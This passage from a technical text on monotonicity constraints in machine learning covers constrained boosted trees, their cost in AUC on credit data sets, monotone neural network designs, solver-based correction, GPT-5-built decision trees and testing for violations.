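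The midpoint cap is stricter than necessary. In an example by Auguste and colleagues, the two sides of a split start at 0.3 and 0.6, and the higher side later splits into leaves of 0.5 and 0.8. Some points on the lower side have a true value of 0.7 and lie opposite the 0.8 leaf. Predicting 0.7 for them would not violate monotonicity, but the midpoint caps them at 0.45. Auguste and colleagues propose two methods that loosen this cap. The faster one raises it to 0.5, the value of the lowest leaf on the other side. The slower one compares leaves only where they can conflict, which allows the prediction of 0.7, but in the worst case it takes about twice as long as the original method.

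*ParamBoost* (2026) replaces the flat steps of ordinary boosted trees with cubic curves, and it can constrain how those curves bend as well as whether they rise or fall. For example, a lender could require each extra unit of debt to add at least as much risk as the one before.

### The price of a constraint

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained models with and without monotonicity constraints on five credit data sets, using XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Koklev also reversed every constraint, but only in XGBoost.

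| Data | Training rows | Features constrained | AUC lost | AUC lost with directions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | about 3.7% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 2.5% |

Sensible constraints barely reduced accuracy on the two largest data sets. On German Credit, the test set of 300 people is too small to distinguish the loss from zero. These losses are small compared with the gap of 13 percentage points in accuracy between Kumar's constrained and unconstrained XGBoost models of earthquake damage.

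However, AUC measures only the ranking. On the Polish Bankruptcy dataset, the squared error of the predicted probabilities rose by 12.9%, which matters to a bank that uses those probabilities to set interest rates.

The last column can help check the constraints. If reversing a set of constraints greatly harms the model, the data support the original directions. On Polish Bankruptcy, the reversed constraints harmed the model only about 1.6 times as much as the intended ones, so the data may give little support to many of those 41 constraints.

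### Neural networks with fixed signs

A neural network is monotone if none of its weights is negative and each neuron's output never falls as its weighted input sum rises. Raising an input then never lowers a later sum. To constrain only some features, a developer can restrict the first-layer weights for those features and keep all later weights non-negative. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes a version that marks each input 1, −1 or 0 for increasing, decreasing or unconstrained.

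This guarantee covers every input and needs no solver, but the simplest version is too restrictive. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain that ReLU neurons with non-negative weights can produce only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. Such a network can't represent a loan that grows with income and then levels off. The function

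f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

does exactly that, rising from 0 to 1 and staying there, but it contains a negative weight.

A second kind of neuron solves the problem. It outputs min(0, s) for a sum s, which is ReLU turned upside down and back to front. The same function is then

f(x) = 1 + min(0, ReLU(x) − 1)

and no weight is negative. Sartor and colleagues prove that a network with three hidden layers that alternate between the two kinds can fit any monotone function at any finite number of points. Older designs used neurons with a limited output range instead, which made training slower and kept the network from following a trend beyond that range.

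Developers can also leave the weights unconstrained and add a penalty during training whenever the output moves the wrong way on sampled inputs. This takes little computation, but the trained network may still violate monotonicity, especially far from the samples. Certification adds a step in which a solver checks the trained network. If the solver finds a violation, the developer trains again with a stronger penalty. Sartor and colleagues class this with the methods that don't guarantee monotonicity. Strictly, a network that passes the check is proved monotone, but training may never produce one that passes, and the check can be prohibitively slow.

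### Correcting training and predictions with a solver

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, use a solver during training and again when the network makes predictions. During training, the solver varies only the monotone features of each row, looking for the worst violation in each direction. The training data for the next round also includes the inputs it finds.

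Violations need labels before a model can be trained on them, and nobody knows the right ones. For classifiers, Sivaraman and colleagues reuse the label of the training row. For example, one of the bank's rows has an income of 39, a contract of 11 and a "medium" loan. The loan tree would give this applicant "high" if the contract were 9, so the method would add the version with a contract of 9 to the data as "medium". This label is a guess, since "no" would also satisfy the rule. For models that predict numbers, the method averages the predictions for the row and its violations and uses the average to label them all, even the row, whose true value is known.

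Retraining removed an average of 62% of the violations on test data. It also reduced the error in predicting Boston house prices from 14.37 to 11.66 when the crime rate was the constrained feature. But the error varied by more than 2 between splits of the data, so this improvement could be partly luck.

To get a guarantee, Sivaraman and colleagues correct the predictions. Their "upper envelope" replaces the prediction for x with the highest prediction for any input that is no higher than x on the monotone features and equal to x on the rest:

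fᵘ(x) = max f(x′), over all x′ with x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ for i in F and x′ⱼ = xⱼ for j outside F

Raising a feature in F only adds inputs to this search, so the maximum can't fall. Similarly, the lower envelope takes the minimum over higher inputs. For incomes from 30 to under 50, the loan tree's upper envelope in contract length gives everyone "high", and its lower envelope gives everyone "medium".

The choice between the lower and upper envelopes can greatly change a model's decisions. In the example of the model with ten yes-or-no questions that approves only the applicant who answers no to all of them, the lower envelope changes that one approval to a rejection, while the upper envelope approves all 1,024 possible forms. Sivaraman and colleagues pick whichever envelope does better on the training data.

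The envelope had little effect on accuracy. On the Auto-MPG data, the network's error was 9.33 before the correction and between 9.19 and 9.63 after it, depending on which features were constrained. With retraining as well, it was between 8.81 and 9.11. The main drawback is speed, because every prediction needs a solver. Each prediction took only a few seconds because one of the two inputs is already known, whereas finding the worst pair anywhere took 48 minutes for a single feature. A few seconds is acceptable for a mortgage decision but not for a service that makes thousands of predictions a second, and the time grows with the size of the network.

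### Asking a language model for a monotone tree

In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 build decision trees with tools for growing, pruning and editing them. The prompt listed the features that should raise or lower the prediction and explained how the researchers would score violations. They then took 100 test rows, tried 100 values of each constrained feature, and counted the rows where the prediction moved in the wrong direction at least once.

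| Data | Ordinary tree: rows with violations | Ordinary tree: AUC | GPT-5's tree: rows with violations | GPT-5's tree: AUC | One constrained LightGBM tree: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 8.5% | 0.67 | 0% | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS | 27.5% | 0.62 | 0% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Loan defaults | 50% | 0.57 | 0% | 0.69 | 0.70 |

On a fourth data set, about blog posts, GPT-5's trees had violations in about 0.5% of rows.

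Asking for monotonicity in a prompt doesn't guarantee it, and finding no violations in 100 rows only limits the share of rows with a violation to about 3%. But the result is an ordinary decision tree, so a program could check it exactly by comparing its leaves. Plain monotonicity gives little reason to prefer GPT-5, since one constrained LightGBM tree did slightly better on all three data sets in the table. A language model could be more useful for requirements that a library has no parameter for.

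### Testing after constrained training

Software designed to train monotone models can fail to do so, as the two LightGBM models with violations showed. Users can also constrain the wrong feature if they reorder the columns, because XGBoost's `(1, 0)` refers to columns by position. Using feature names avoids this. According to the documentation, one training option, reduced gradient, doesn't support the constraints. Even when a tree outputs several class scores at once, XGBoost constrains each one separately, so the predicted class needs testing.

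Even a perfect constraint covers only part of what people may require. Constraints on single features can't express Kumar's rule about sites that are both far from a free face and weakly shaken, which is why Kumar alternates between checking a model and fixing it. The bank's rule that 10 of income makes up for one unit of contract length is also out of reach. A model with the score

income + 20 × contract

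rises with both features, but an applicant who has 10 more income and one unit less of contract scores 10 points lower. A solver or a test with generated pairs can find this violation, and no setting for either feature alone would have prevented it.

A tester also needs new inputs after a model is retrained on violations. The old failures are still useful as regression tests, but the retrained model may pass them and fail on similar cases. For the same reason, it helps to search for new violations with a different method from the one that found the training examples. MLCheck found different models unfair depending on which of its two kinds of surrogate it used, so a developer who retrained until a search with one kind found no violations could have stopped too early.
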